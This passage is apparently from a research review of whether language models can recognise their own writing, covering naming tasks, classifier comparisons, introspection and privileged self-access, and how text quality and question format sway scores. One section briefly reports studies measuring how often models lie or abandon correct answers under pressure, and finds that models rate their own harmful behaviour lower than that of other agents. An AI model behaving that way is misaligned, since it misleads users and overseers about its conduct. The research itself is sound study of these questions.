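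Still, a preference for several famous names cannot fully explain a score of 10%. A model that could only tell Claude's texts from the rest, and answered "GPT-4.1" for everything else, would identify all of Claude's and GPT-4.1's texts correctly and score 20%. The models averaged about half that. Either they could not reliably tell Claude's texts from GPT's, or each preferred a single name so strongly that its answers did not show even this distinction. Checking whether a model gives the name "Claude" a higher probability after reading Claude's texts than after reading others would help separate these possibilities, but this too requires graded scores.

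### Knowing a name without knowing the style

A model that can't give its own name can't pick itself from a list. Bai and colleagues tested whether models could name themselves by asking each of ten models "Who are you?" ten times. Nine models named the right family every time. GLM was right half the time and otherwise identified itself as Claude. When asked what each listed model was, all ten recognised Claude and DeepSeek, and most recognised Gemini, GPT and Qwen, but few recognised GLM.

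Bai and colleagues argue that, outside the GPT family, a model that knows its family should be able to recognize its own writing, since only OpenAI had more than one model on the list. But asking a model "Who are you?" doesn't test whether it connects its name with a style of writing. An assistant can learn to introduce itself as Qwen from a few training examples that contain no information about how Qwen writes. For most of the models, the results rule out ignorance of the family name as the main reason for failure, but not ignorance of the style.

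According to Bai and colleagues, GLM often identifies itself as Claude and associates Claude with good writing, so it may falsely claim many texts because they are well written. Other studies have found a tendency to claim the better text, whoever wrote it, even in models that name themselves correctly.

Bai and colleagues also examined the reasoning of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM in the naming task. The traces often describe GPT, Claude and Gemini as the top tier and associate good writing with them. Claude's reasoning suggests that Chinese models "might have slightly different patterns". Other traces use parts of a model's name as evidence, for example inferring from "flash" that Gemini 2.5 Flash favours speed over depth. These are beliefs about reputation and require no information about how the listed models write. The stated reasons may not have determined the answers, but they are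 consistent with the way the answers cluster on GPT and Claude.

In one trace, GPT-5 does cite a feature of the text, a sentence of the form "not merely X but Y", and attributes the text to Claude on the grounds that Claude often uses this phrase. Gemini had written the text. In Bai and colleagues' count of the 500-word texts, Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model, and Claude used it much less. The phrase was a real cue to authorship, but GPT-5 linked it to the wrong model. This mistaken link may come from GPT-5's training data, or GPT-5 may have made it up on the spot.

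Barkhordar and Thapa measured how often the same kind of error occurs in code. They gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, two solutions to the same problem, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and told it the names of both authors. It was right 7.8% of the time when asked which solution Opus had written, and 31.1% of the time when asked which one Gemini had written. Guessing would give 50% on either question. On 68.1% of the problems it assigned both solutions to the wrong authors, as the hypothetical inverted judge would.

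The two models' programs were easy to tell apart. Opus included a docstring, a short description inside the program, in only 7 of its 257 solutions, and attributing the program without one to Opus is right 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, tended to attribute the program with a docstring to Claude. That would have been correct for Claude Haiku 4.5, which put docstrings in 98% of its solutions. GPT-5.3-Codex may have applied a fair description of one Claude model to another, or it may have assumed that the more polished program came from the more prestigious model. Barkhordar and Thapa's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

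Errors like these support a particular version of the missing-knowledge explanation. The model detects the difference between two styles, and the difference affects its answer, but it has a wrong belief about whose style is whose. Averaging such results with others would be misleading, because a judge that is right 8% of the time and one that is right 92% of the time average out to pure chance. (Two other authors in the code experiment, Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiMo-V2-Pro, produced a milder inversion, with three judges scoring between 39.7% and 43.3%.)

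### Was the prompt to blame?

To test whether their prompts had caused the failure, Bai and colleagues ran a second round, the hint condition, in which each prompt began by stating that one of the ten listed models had generated the text. They argue that this is a best case for the models because it makes the task fully transparent, so a failure caused by prompting should largely disappear. But GPT-4.1's F1 score on the yes-or-no task rose somewhat and was still low, accuracy at naming the model stayed at around 10%, and the answers still clustered on GPT and Claude. They conclude that the limits are fundamental rather than a product of the method.

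This is good evidence that uncertainty about the possible authors was not the main problem. It doesn't rule out other faults in the question, because the hint changed only one thing. The hint was also incomplete, since the prompt still did not tell the model which of the ten names was its own. Qwen could work that out from its family name, but GPT-5, which in at least one case took "gpt-5" for an invented name, could not. A model with that belief has a further reason to answer "no", because it cannot find itself on the list.

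The hint also did not include how many texts each model had written. Adding that each had written exactly 100 of the 1,000 would have tested whether the preference for famous names came from a reasonable guess about which models write the most. Bai and colleagues also did not try placing two texts side by side or giving labelled examples. They acknowledge that their prompt design may have biased the answers, but they regard the similar results with and without the hint as a sign that the patterns are robust. This is limited reassurance, because two similar prompts can share the same fault.

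### The naming task on newer models

Desai and colleagues ran the closest thing to a repeat of the naming task on late-2026 models. They gave the models no list of names and asked for observations and reasoning as well as an answer. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right developer.

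| Model answering | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from eight other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still defaulted to popular names, much like the models of 2025. They mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic and almost never recognised a text from a smaller developer. DeepSeek's 28.7% is no better than it would get by always naming the same large developer, if each of the three had written about a third of those texts.

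The other three models identified the right developer at least 97.5% of the time, which no prior could do alone. A preference for famous developers might lead a model to answer OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but it wouldn't help the model choose correctly among the three. Opus 5.5 even identified the developers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out after it did.

Scoring by developer is more lenient than scoring by exact name, but that alone doesn't explain the improvement since 2025. If one of Bai and colleagues' models could tell Claude from GPT that reliably, it should have scored about 20% or more on exact names, unless it also made further mistakes within the GPT family. In a small preliminary experiment, they also found that asking for the family instead of the exact model did not help. The two studies used different texts and prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

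When the three stronger models don't recognise a style, they also guess a famous name. Opus 5.5 credited 88% of Kimi K2's texts to Claude, and Argon credited 93%. But Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by the later Kimi K2.5.

Desai and colleagues think a model's success at naming an author depends mainly on how much of that author's writing it saw in training. They cite an estimate that AI produced 31.1% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. The models also had to name human writers from a single text, and those results fit this account. Opus 5.5 and Argon first rated their familiarity with each writer's name from 0 to 3. They then identified about 60% of texts by writers they had rated 3, and between 1% and 4% of texts by those they had rated 0.

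If exposure is what matters, the failures of 2025 look more like missing knowledge than like the architectural limit that Bai and colleagues suspected, though the developers may have changed much else since. Exposure would also explain why the newest models so rarely name one another exactly. Fable 5.2, like Opus 5.5, did far better on older models. It gave the exact name for 64% of texts by the three oldest, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. When the three strongest models miss the exact name, they usually name an older model from the same developer. A Claude model reading its own essay is therefore likely to credit it to an earlier Claude, and if someone asked whether it had written the essay, "no" would be the answer most consistent with that attribution.

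## Whether the classifier and the model are given the same task

A trained classifier learns from thousands of labelled texts how each author on a fixed list writes. It outputs a position on that list and the researchers supply the name for that position, so the classifier never has to identify any author as itself. A language model usually gets only the question and the text. It must already have learned how some author writes, and it must connect that style with a name or, when the question is "did you write this?", with itself.

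Without labels the classifier could only guess, because the weights in its output layer would be untrained. So if a language model scores at chance without labels, that doesn't show it is worse than the classifier at noticing style. Comparing the classifier's 97.1% with the language models' 10% hides this difference in training, and also the fact that the two tests used different texts, different models and lists of different lengths (five names for the classifier, ten for the language models).

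### What training can teach a model about its own style

Developers collect a model's pretraining data before the model writes anything, so the data can't contain its texts. It can contain texts by older models, but if these are labelled with an author at all, the label is likely to be a widely used product such as ChatGPT. A model could learn from this material how AI text sounds in general and how a few well-known older models wrote, but almost nothing about itself. It is largely unknown how much labelled AI text the data contains, but models' answers are consistent with this explanation. They default to GPT and Claude, and Opus 5.5 can name some older models exactly but none from 2026. The data may not even include the model's own name, as GPT-5 treated "gpt-5" as an invented name.

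A model is more likely to gain experience with its own style during post-training. When developers use reinforcement learning to optimise a model for preferred answers, the model writes the answers itself. Its parameters therefore change in response to its own text over many rounds, although nothing labels that text as its own.

Familiarity could build up anyway. According to *From Simulation to Enaction*, the next-token probabilities of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were most concentrated when the model, in its default assistant role, read text it had written in that role. This is the combination that post-training rehearses. But when the researchers told all the models to act as a pirate or a scientist, each model's probabilities were still more concentrated after its own text than after another model's text in the same role. Rehearsal of the assistant role can't explain that part of the effect.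 A simpler reason is that text drawn from a model's own probabilities suits that model in any role. (A comparison between base and chat versions of Llama, which comes up later with the interventions, tests the role of post-training more directly.)

### Both sides on the same texts

Barkhordar and Thapa compared language models with a classifier on the same code. They showed each language model its own solution to a Python problem next to another model's and asked which one it had written. They also trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression on short runs of characters, on at most about 206 programs per model, four fifths of the 257 problems. It then made the same kind of two-way choice on problems it had not trained on. Depending on the pair of models, the classifier was right 74% to 100% of the time, and the language models 29% to 84%.

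So a difference in texts can't explain the gap, at least for code. Labels still could, because the classifier had them and the models did not. But a model that only lacked knowledge of its own style should score about 50%, and 11 of the 14 results differed significantly from that. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 31.5% against GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 29% and 31% against all three of its opponents. Most judges tended to claim the longer and better documented program, so accuracy closely tracked the share of pairs in which the judge's own program was longer (a correlation of 0.93). That rule requires no knowledge of one's own style. When a script stripped out comments, docstrings, type annotations and local names, GPT-5's accuracy against Grok 4 Fast fell from 81.9% to 45.2%, while the classifier still scored 93.9%.

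The nearest equivalent for prose is the naming task in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analysed the same political statements under the same instructions. Claude then had to pick the author of each analysis from the four names.

| Judge | Labelled examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 70.4% correct |
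| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 in the prompt | 99.6% correct |
| Llama-3.3-70B | none | 20–24% correct (small sample) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 in the prompt | 38.7% correct |
| T5, a small model fine-tuned as a classifier | about 1,100 | F1 of 0.991 |

Claude and Llama chose among four options, so random guessing would score 25%. T5 had a harder task because it had a fifth option, "unknown". It also learned mostly from labels that Claude had supplied after seeing the examples. Those labels were almost always right, but T5's score is still not an independent check on Claude's.

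Claude's score rose from 70.4% to 99.6% with forty labeled examples, as the missing-knowledge explanation predicts. Examples can also make a question clearer, but "which of these four wrote this?" was already fairly clear, so most of the gain probably came from learning which name belongs to which style. Llama gained much less from the same number of examples, so the benefit also depends on how well a model can use the labels.

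The results for each author don't support Dietrich's view that Claude's lead over Llama without examples is initial evidence of self-recognition. Claude recognised 96.9% of Gemini's texts and only 79.1% of its own. Dietrich's reason is that Claude was one of the four authors and Llama was not, but a more capable judge with broader knowledge of other models would show the same lead.

*AwarenessBench* brings the model's task even closer to the classifier's. It first shows the model one text by "Entity 1" and one by "Entity 2". One version of the test then asks which entity wrote each text in a new pair. The first two texts serve as labelled examples, which the usual question doesn't provide. The model also doesn't need self-knowledge, because it can match the new texts to the old ones without identifying itself as one of the entities.

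### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A model could do without labels if it had information about itself that outsiders lack, which researchers call privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define introspection. A system introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever has not introspected, because anyone could have read it. By the same standard, a model that recognizes its own essay from the word choice is not introspecting. The trained classifier is the third party here, so the model would have to identify its own text more reliably than the classifier does.

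In a test of the definition, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then said whether their own temperature (the randomness setting) was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models reading the same sentences.

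This is a hard test because the sampling program applies temperature after the network has computed its probabilities. The activations therefore reflect the temperature only through the tokens already chosen, and those tokens reveal little about it. Even Sun and colleagues' trained classifier usually picked the wrong temperature. The result shows that a model can give a plausible report about itself by reasoning about models in general. It is weaker evidence about properties that the activations do contain.

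The main evidence for privileged access is older and comes from fine-tuning. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt without first writing the answer, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

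"Looking Inward" fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama then predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too. The method did not carry over to related tests of self-awareness. It also failed on long outputs such as stories, and authorship questions usually concern texts much longer than a single word or number.

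The 17 points may only reflect how similar the models' answers are. Suppose two versions of a model, trained from different random starting points, give the same answer to 90% of questions, and an unrelated model agrees with them on 60%. If one of the two versions is asked to predict each model's answers and simply gives its own, it will be right every time about itself, 90% of the time about the other version and 60% of the time about the unrelated model. It will look self-aware only because no other model resembles it as closely as it resembles itself. A fair test needs an outside predictor that is almost identical to the model being predicted, and GPT-4o and Llama are not that similar.

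Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran such a test on 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting point. For pairs of sentences that were nearly identical, they took two measurements from each model:

- the direct preference, log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2), which comes straight from the model's probabilities
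- the stated preference, the same kind of difference between the two possible answers when the prompt asks which sentence is better English

They then correlated the stated preferences of each model with the direct preferences of every model, itself included. If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of any other model, even a near-twin. Correlations with unrelated models were lower by about 0.03, but correlations with near-twins and members of the same family did not differ significantly from the model's correlation with itself. Similarity between models explained the pattern, and no correlation exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences that have no correct continuation.

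This matters for authorship because low perplexity is one cue to its own writing that a model gets without any labels. If a model's answers barely reflect the probabilities it assigns, it will not easily use low perplexity to report that it wrote a text. The result may not carry over to essays, though, because many of the sentence pairs differed by one word, while in an essay hundreds of small differences in probability add up. The models also had no training in reporting on themselves, whereas Binder and colleagues found their effect in models that did.

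Later studies that used such training have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how each of them behaves when a prompt changes. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports that a model trained to describe a target model's activations usually does better if it starts as a copy of the target. Resemblance may explain this result too, since a copy already represents information in the same way as the target.

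### Self-descriptions that would fit any assistant

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-knowledge on behaviour that matters more than second characters. They measured, across many situations, how often twelve model set-ups from six companies did things such as lie or abandon a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect.

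| Information in the prompt | Model predicting itself | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

More information helped, but asking about "you" did not. The average of other models' predictions about themselves also matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging removes noise from the other models' answers. In a fairer comparison, a single model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear gain over smaller models.

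The models differed enough for self-knowledge to be useful. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policy, up to 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. The word "you" changed the level of the answers, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A question about authorship could similarly shift how readily a model says "yes" without changing how well it tells texts apart.

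Predicting a rate is still a different problem from recognising a text. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one answer can be present in the computation that produces it, but that a rate across many situations isn't present in any single computation. Authorship looks more like a property of one answer. While a model reads an essay, it computes how probable each word would have been if it were the writer. The model therefore has information that it lacks when asked about its general habits, and that an outsider without access to its parameters can only estimate.

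A model would not need introspection in any deep sense to use those numbers. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) count a model as introspecting only if it has privileged access to its own states and also represents them as states, rather than merely computing with them. Even Binder and colleagues' result does not meet that standard, because a model could succeed by running the computation it would use to answer. The distinction hardly matters for authorship. A model that says "yes" because a text resembles what it would have written has a good reason for its answer, though it will also tend to claim texts by closely related models.

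Their experiments are more useful here for showing which controls are needed. Earlier studies derived labels from a model's activations and counted the model's success at predicting those labels as introspection. In one case, the label recorded how strongly a model held to a fact that the prompt contradicted. Llama 3 70B predicted this label with 46% accuracy, but a linear probe given only the input representations of two names from the prompt reached 50%. The same check can be applied to authorship, using a classifier given only the words of the text.

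In another experiment, Singh and colleagues altered some models' activations and asked the models whether anything had interfered with their "thoughts". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often tell these trials from normal ones. But they also reported interference when the prompt merely told them that they were obsessed with some topic, and when given both explanations to choose from, they could not tell which was right. Just as they detected something odd but misjudged its source, a model could likewise mistake familiarity for authorship. A good authorship test should therefore include texts by others that are as predictable to the model as its own.

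### Wrong names and wrong verdicts

Missing knowledge explains well why models name the wrong author. A model can't name an author whose writing it has never seen under that author's name, and its own writing is the clearest example. This explains why the newest models credit one another's texts to older models from the same developer, why GPT-5.3-Codex judged Claude Opus 4.6 by a habit of Claude Haiku 4.5, and why Claude improved after 40 examples. It also explains why a model may fail to tell its own text from another model's, but to score below chance on code, a model must also be applying a wrong rule.

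It does not explain failure on the own-versus-human task, where knowing how AI text sounds is enough. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models each write 1,000 texts, then asked all 15 whether these texts and 1,000 human ones came from a human or a machine. The eight models from 2026 averaged 93.7% accuracy without labelled examples, and they were not consistently more accurate on their own texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best detector, scored 94.2% when the machine texts were its own and at least 98.6% when they came from any other model.

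Older models may do badly because they are unfamiliar with AI text in general. The two oldest in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and Mixtral 8×22B, averaged 52.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a detector unfamiliar with AI text should respond to human and machine texts alike, and some detectors don't. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), which tested detection on classical Chinese poetry, found that the Chinese model Doubao Seed-1.6 recognised 37.3% of GPT-4.1's poems as AI-written but only 16.1% of its own. Doubao's poems may have been better imitations, so this case is open to doubt.

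Qwen2.5-72B's poor result is harder to excuse. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, its average accuracy was 48.5% and its F1 was 2.5%. These figures imply that it labelled about 1% of the machine texts and about 4% of the human texts as machine-written. Such low rates point to a strong bias against answering "machine", and the model also gave that answer more often for human texts than for machine texts.

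## How question format and text quality move the score

Blandfort and Pawar say it is contested whether language models can recognise their own writing. Two papers from 2024 reported that some models could, a third from the same year found no general ability, and in 2025 Bai and colleagues found that ten models failed. The studies used different tests. Some showed the model one text and others showed it two, and the competing author could be a person or another model. The quality of the model's own text relative to the other also varied, which matters a lot because many models claim whichever text they judge to be better.

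### Early results in both directions

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. They then showed a model its own summary next to one by a person or another model and asked which it had written. In a separate prompt, they asked which it preferred. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the summaries. The score is the average probability the model gave to its own summary, where 0.5 is chance.

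| Model | Articles | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" | Authorship answer flipped with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.67 | 0.71 | 31% of pairs |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.75 | 0.91 | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.54 | 0.58 | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.48 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | XSUM | 0.51 | 0.51 | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.51 | 100% |

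Panickssery and colleagues report 73.5% accuracy for GPT-4 and more than 50% for all three models, which overstates how well the two weaker models did. Llama 2 chose based on the order of the two texts in every CNN/DailyMail pair, so its score there had to be near 0.5 whether or not it could recognize its own style.

The two middle columns rise and fall together. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, and one of their experiments partly supports this. They labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32, so being told who wrote a summary can change which one it prefers. On CNN/DailyMail the swap made little difference (0.94 against 0.89), so GPT-4 was responding to something in the summaries themselves. It could then have answered the authorship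 question by picking the summary it preferred, and since it was the strongest of the three models, it would usually have been right.

The pattern of errors fits this reading. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. But GPT-4 was no better at ruling out Llama 2's summaries than at ruling out GPT-3.5's, which fits less well because Llama 2 was the weaker writer by most measures.

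Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) reported the other positive result in *Me, Myself, and AI*. According to *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, several models exceeded chance at picking their own text from a pair in which a person had written the other. This is an own-versus-human task, so a model could pass by spotting AI text in general. (People scored 100% in a pilot of the version that *AwarenessBench* adapted from it.)

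Even in paired tests of the same models, changing the text could reverse their ranking. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

### Picking the best answer

The negative result came from *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024). Ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, wrote "security questions" whose answers should let a model recognise itself. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or a company. Each model then had to pick its own answer out of two, three or five.

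When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Across the ten models, weaker ones consistently chose answers by stronger ones, stronger ones chose their own, and they roughly agreed on whose answers were best. Their ranking resembled public leaderboards, except for GPT-4's position. The overall pattern stayed the same when Davidson and colleagues instead asked the models which answer they preferred.

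In a further test, they hid the questions and paired answers to different questions. Many models' choices then moved towards 50%. Stylistic habits should partly carry over from one question to another, as they did for Sun and colleagues' classifier. Quality is much harder to judge without knowing the question, so this result suggests that the models chose mainly by quality.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training is responsible. A model optimised for preferred answers may treat any answer that would earn a high reward as one it would have written. If annotators at different developers have similar tastes, the developers' models would also rank the same answers highest. The experiments do not test this conjecture.

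Some choices did depend on cues to authorship. Claude 3 Opus often opened with a partial refusal, and Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user or express excitement. Among answers of up to 100 words, Opus picked its own 62% of the time when they had neither such an opening nor a refusal, and 82% of the time when they had an opening. Llama 3 70B picked its own 67% of the time when they were plain answers and 88% of the time when they were refusals. Quality does not easily explain why a model would pick a refusal as its own, unless it treats the refusal as the proper answer.

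### How quality alone produces both results

The quality heuristic is the rule of claiming the text that seems better, whoever wrote it. Its effect on a score depends on the competition, and a calculation with ratings from Arena shows by how much. Arena is a website where people compare answers by two models and vote for one. It turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If a model's rating is D points above its rival's, the expected share of votes for its answer is

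P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A judge that cannot recognise its own text can still score above or below chance, depending on the competitor. Suppose a judge has GPT-4.1 mini's rating of 1382, shares the preferences of Arena's voters, and always claims the text it prefers. Against Llama 3.1 8B, rated 1211, D is 171 and the judge claims its own text in 73% of pairs. Against Claude Opus 4.1, rated 1447, D is −65 and it claims its own text in only 41%. A study that used only Llama as the competitor would report that the model recognises itself, while one that used only Opus would report that it does worse than chance. A study that used both equally often would report 57%.

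### One text or two

A judge that sees one text at a time can also get a misleading score from a general readiness to say "yes" or "no". *Self-Generated Text Recognition* deals with this by using the same balanced score as Barkhordar and Thapa. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

balanced score = ½ · H + ½ · (1 − F).

Always answering "yes" (H = F = 1) and always answering "no" (H = F = 0) both give 0.5.

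The hypothetical cautious and eager judges, whose plain accuracies were 90.5% and 54.5%, both have a balanced score of 72.5%. But a more extreme criterion can still lower the balanced score. A judge with the same sensitivity that labeled only 12% of its own texts and 0.2% of the others as its own would score 56%. A balanced score near 50% on single texts is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot distinguish its own texts from others.

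When a judge chooses between two texts, its threshold for answering yes doesn't matter. If it scores each text and claims the one with the higher score, its accuracy equals its AUC. With the same knowledge, the cautious judge would be right in 88% of pairs, compared with 72.5% of yes-or-no questions. However, a judge can favor a text because of its position in the pair. Swapping the order prevents this bias from raising accuracy, but a strong bias still pulls accuracy towards 50%, as it did for Llama 2.

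Panickssery and colleagues also showed models one summary at a time and concluded that only GPT-4 could tell authors apart in that format. Their measure may have favoured GPT-4 because GPT-4 leaned heavily towards "no", while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards "yes". The measure divides a model's probability of "yes" for its own summary by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" for its own summary and another. A model that gives 10% for its own summary and 5% for the other scores 0.67. A model that gives 95% and 90% scores only 0.51, although in both cases the odds of "yes" are 2.1 times as high for the model's own summary. GPT-4's scores on XSUM were 0.71 against human summaries, 0.64 against Llama 2's and 0.53 against GPT-3.5's. The other two models may have distinguished their own summaries better than their scores of about 0.5 suggest.

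A model can score well below chance on single texts, which a reluctance to say "yes" cannot explain. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked three small open-weight models about one text at a time. Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model averaged about 49%, where guessing gives 50%, but Qwen3-8B averaged 39% and scored 33% when the other texts came from ChatGPT. Qwen must have said "yes" to ChatGPT's texts more often than to its own. The quality heuristic would produce this if Qwen rated ChatGPT's texts higher, but the study did not ask it to compare their quality.

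### The same models in every format

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* is the most systematic attempt to measure how much of the disagreement comes from test design. It tested 21 models from seven companies, three of them both with and without written reasoning, and ran 13 of the models in every format. The texts were answers to 250 prompts in four domains: summaries of how-to articles, open-ended conversation, questions on sensitive topics, and programming problems. Other models in the set wrote the competing texts, so recognizing AI text in general did not help.

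The candidate texts appeared either in the user's message or as the assistant's earlier replies. In the second case, the user then explained that another model's text might have replaced one of the replies. The researchers told the model that exactly one text in each pair was its own, or that a single text had a 50% chance of being its own. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the texts or the meaning of the two answer digits the second time.

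Models were typically more accurate with pairs than with single texts, and more accurate when the texts were in the user's message than in the assistant's turn. Accuracy also varied more between models with pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right on about 80% of pairs or more in every domain, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell significantly below chance in several domains. With single texts, most models were close to 50% and the ranking changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to eighth and Qwen from third to twelfth, while Opus 4.1 still did well in three of the four domains and GPT-4.1 in all four.

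The domain mattered too. On the sensitive questions, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B did much better with single texts than with pairs. It had refused to answer most of these questions, and the researchers think the refusals explain the difference.

To measure the role of quality, the study compared accuracy with the gap in Arena rating between the judge and the other author. In all four formats, models were more accurate against lower-rated authors. For a given model and domain, the rating gap explained between 23% and 34% of the variation in accuracy (measured by R²).

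| Presentation | Place of the text | Rise in accuracy per 100 rating points | Average accuracy fitted at equal rating | Models fitted above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | User's message | 15 points | 59.9% | 21 of 23 |
| Single | User's message | 6 points | 54.0% | 19 of 23 |
| Pair | Assistant's turn | 9 points | 59.8% | 12 of 12 |
| Single | Assistant's turn | 5 points | 51.6% | 8 of 12 |

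(A model with and without reasoning counts twice here, and Qwen 2.5 7B is missing because it has no rating.)

The slope of 15 points is about what the quality heuristic predicts. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 100 points raises the expected share of votes from 50% to 64%. On average, the models' accuracy in pairs therefore depended on the rating gap about as strongly as if they had voted for the better answer, but an R² of about 0.3 means that individual results varied widely around that average. The slopes for single texts look shallower partly because half of each balanced score comes from the model's own texts, which are the same whoever the competitor is, so an effect of equal strength looks half as large.

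The researchers also asked 18 models about quality, using nearly the same prompts. In pairs, models that more often picked their own text as the better one also more often picked it as their own, with an R² of 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the domain. With single texts, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. Models may still rely on quality when they see only one text, because scores that all lie near 50% differ mainly by noise, which hides a correlation. The correlation with Arena ratings was also about as strong for single texts as for pairs.

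Like the matching columns for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, this correlation doesn't show whether a model claims a text because it likes the text or likes the text because it recognises its own writing. The link with Arena ratings is better evidence for the quality heuristic, because those ratings come from human votes and cannot depend on whether a model recognises its own writing.

### Recognition at equal rating

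If only text quality affected the score, a model would score 50% against an author with the same rating, but most models score higher. When the pair is in the user's message, the fitted accuracy at equal rating is 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.1. For 17 of the 23 entries in that format, the whole 95% interval lies above 50%. GPT-4.1 mini is an exception, at 52% with an interval from 48% to 56%, so the hypothetical judge with its rating may be close to the real model.

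These values come from a straight line fitted to the data, and some are extrapolated beyond the comparisons in the study. Llama 3.1 8B often scored below chance, yet its fitted accuracy at equal rating is 64%. It never judged a text by an equally rated model, because every other rated model in the study was at least 82 points above it. The researchers acknowledge that the intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because many judges read texts by the same authors.

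A more direct check uses only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other. If better models score higher merely because their texts are usually better, their advantage should disappear in these pairs, and it nearly does. In the paired format, the correlation between a model's rating and its accuracy fell from 0.58–0.80 to 0.03–0.27. Some models, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still did well. However, there were few such pairs, and a larger share of them came from the same developer, whose models may write alike.

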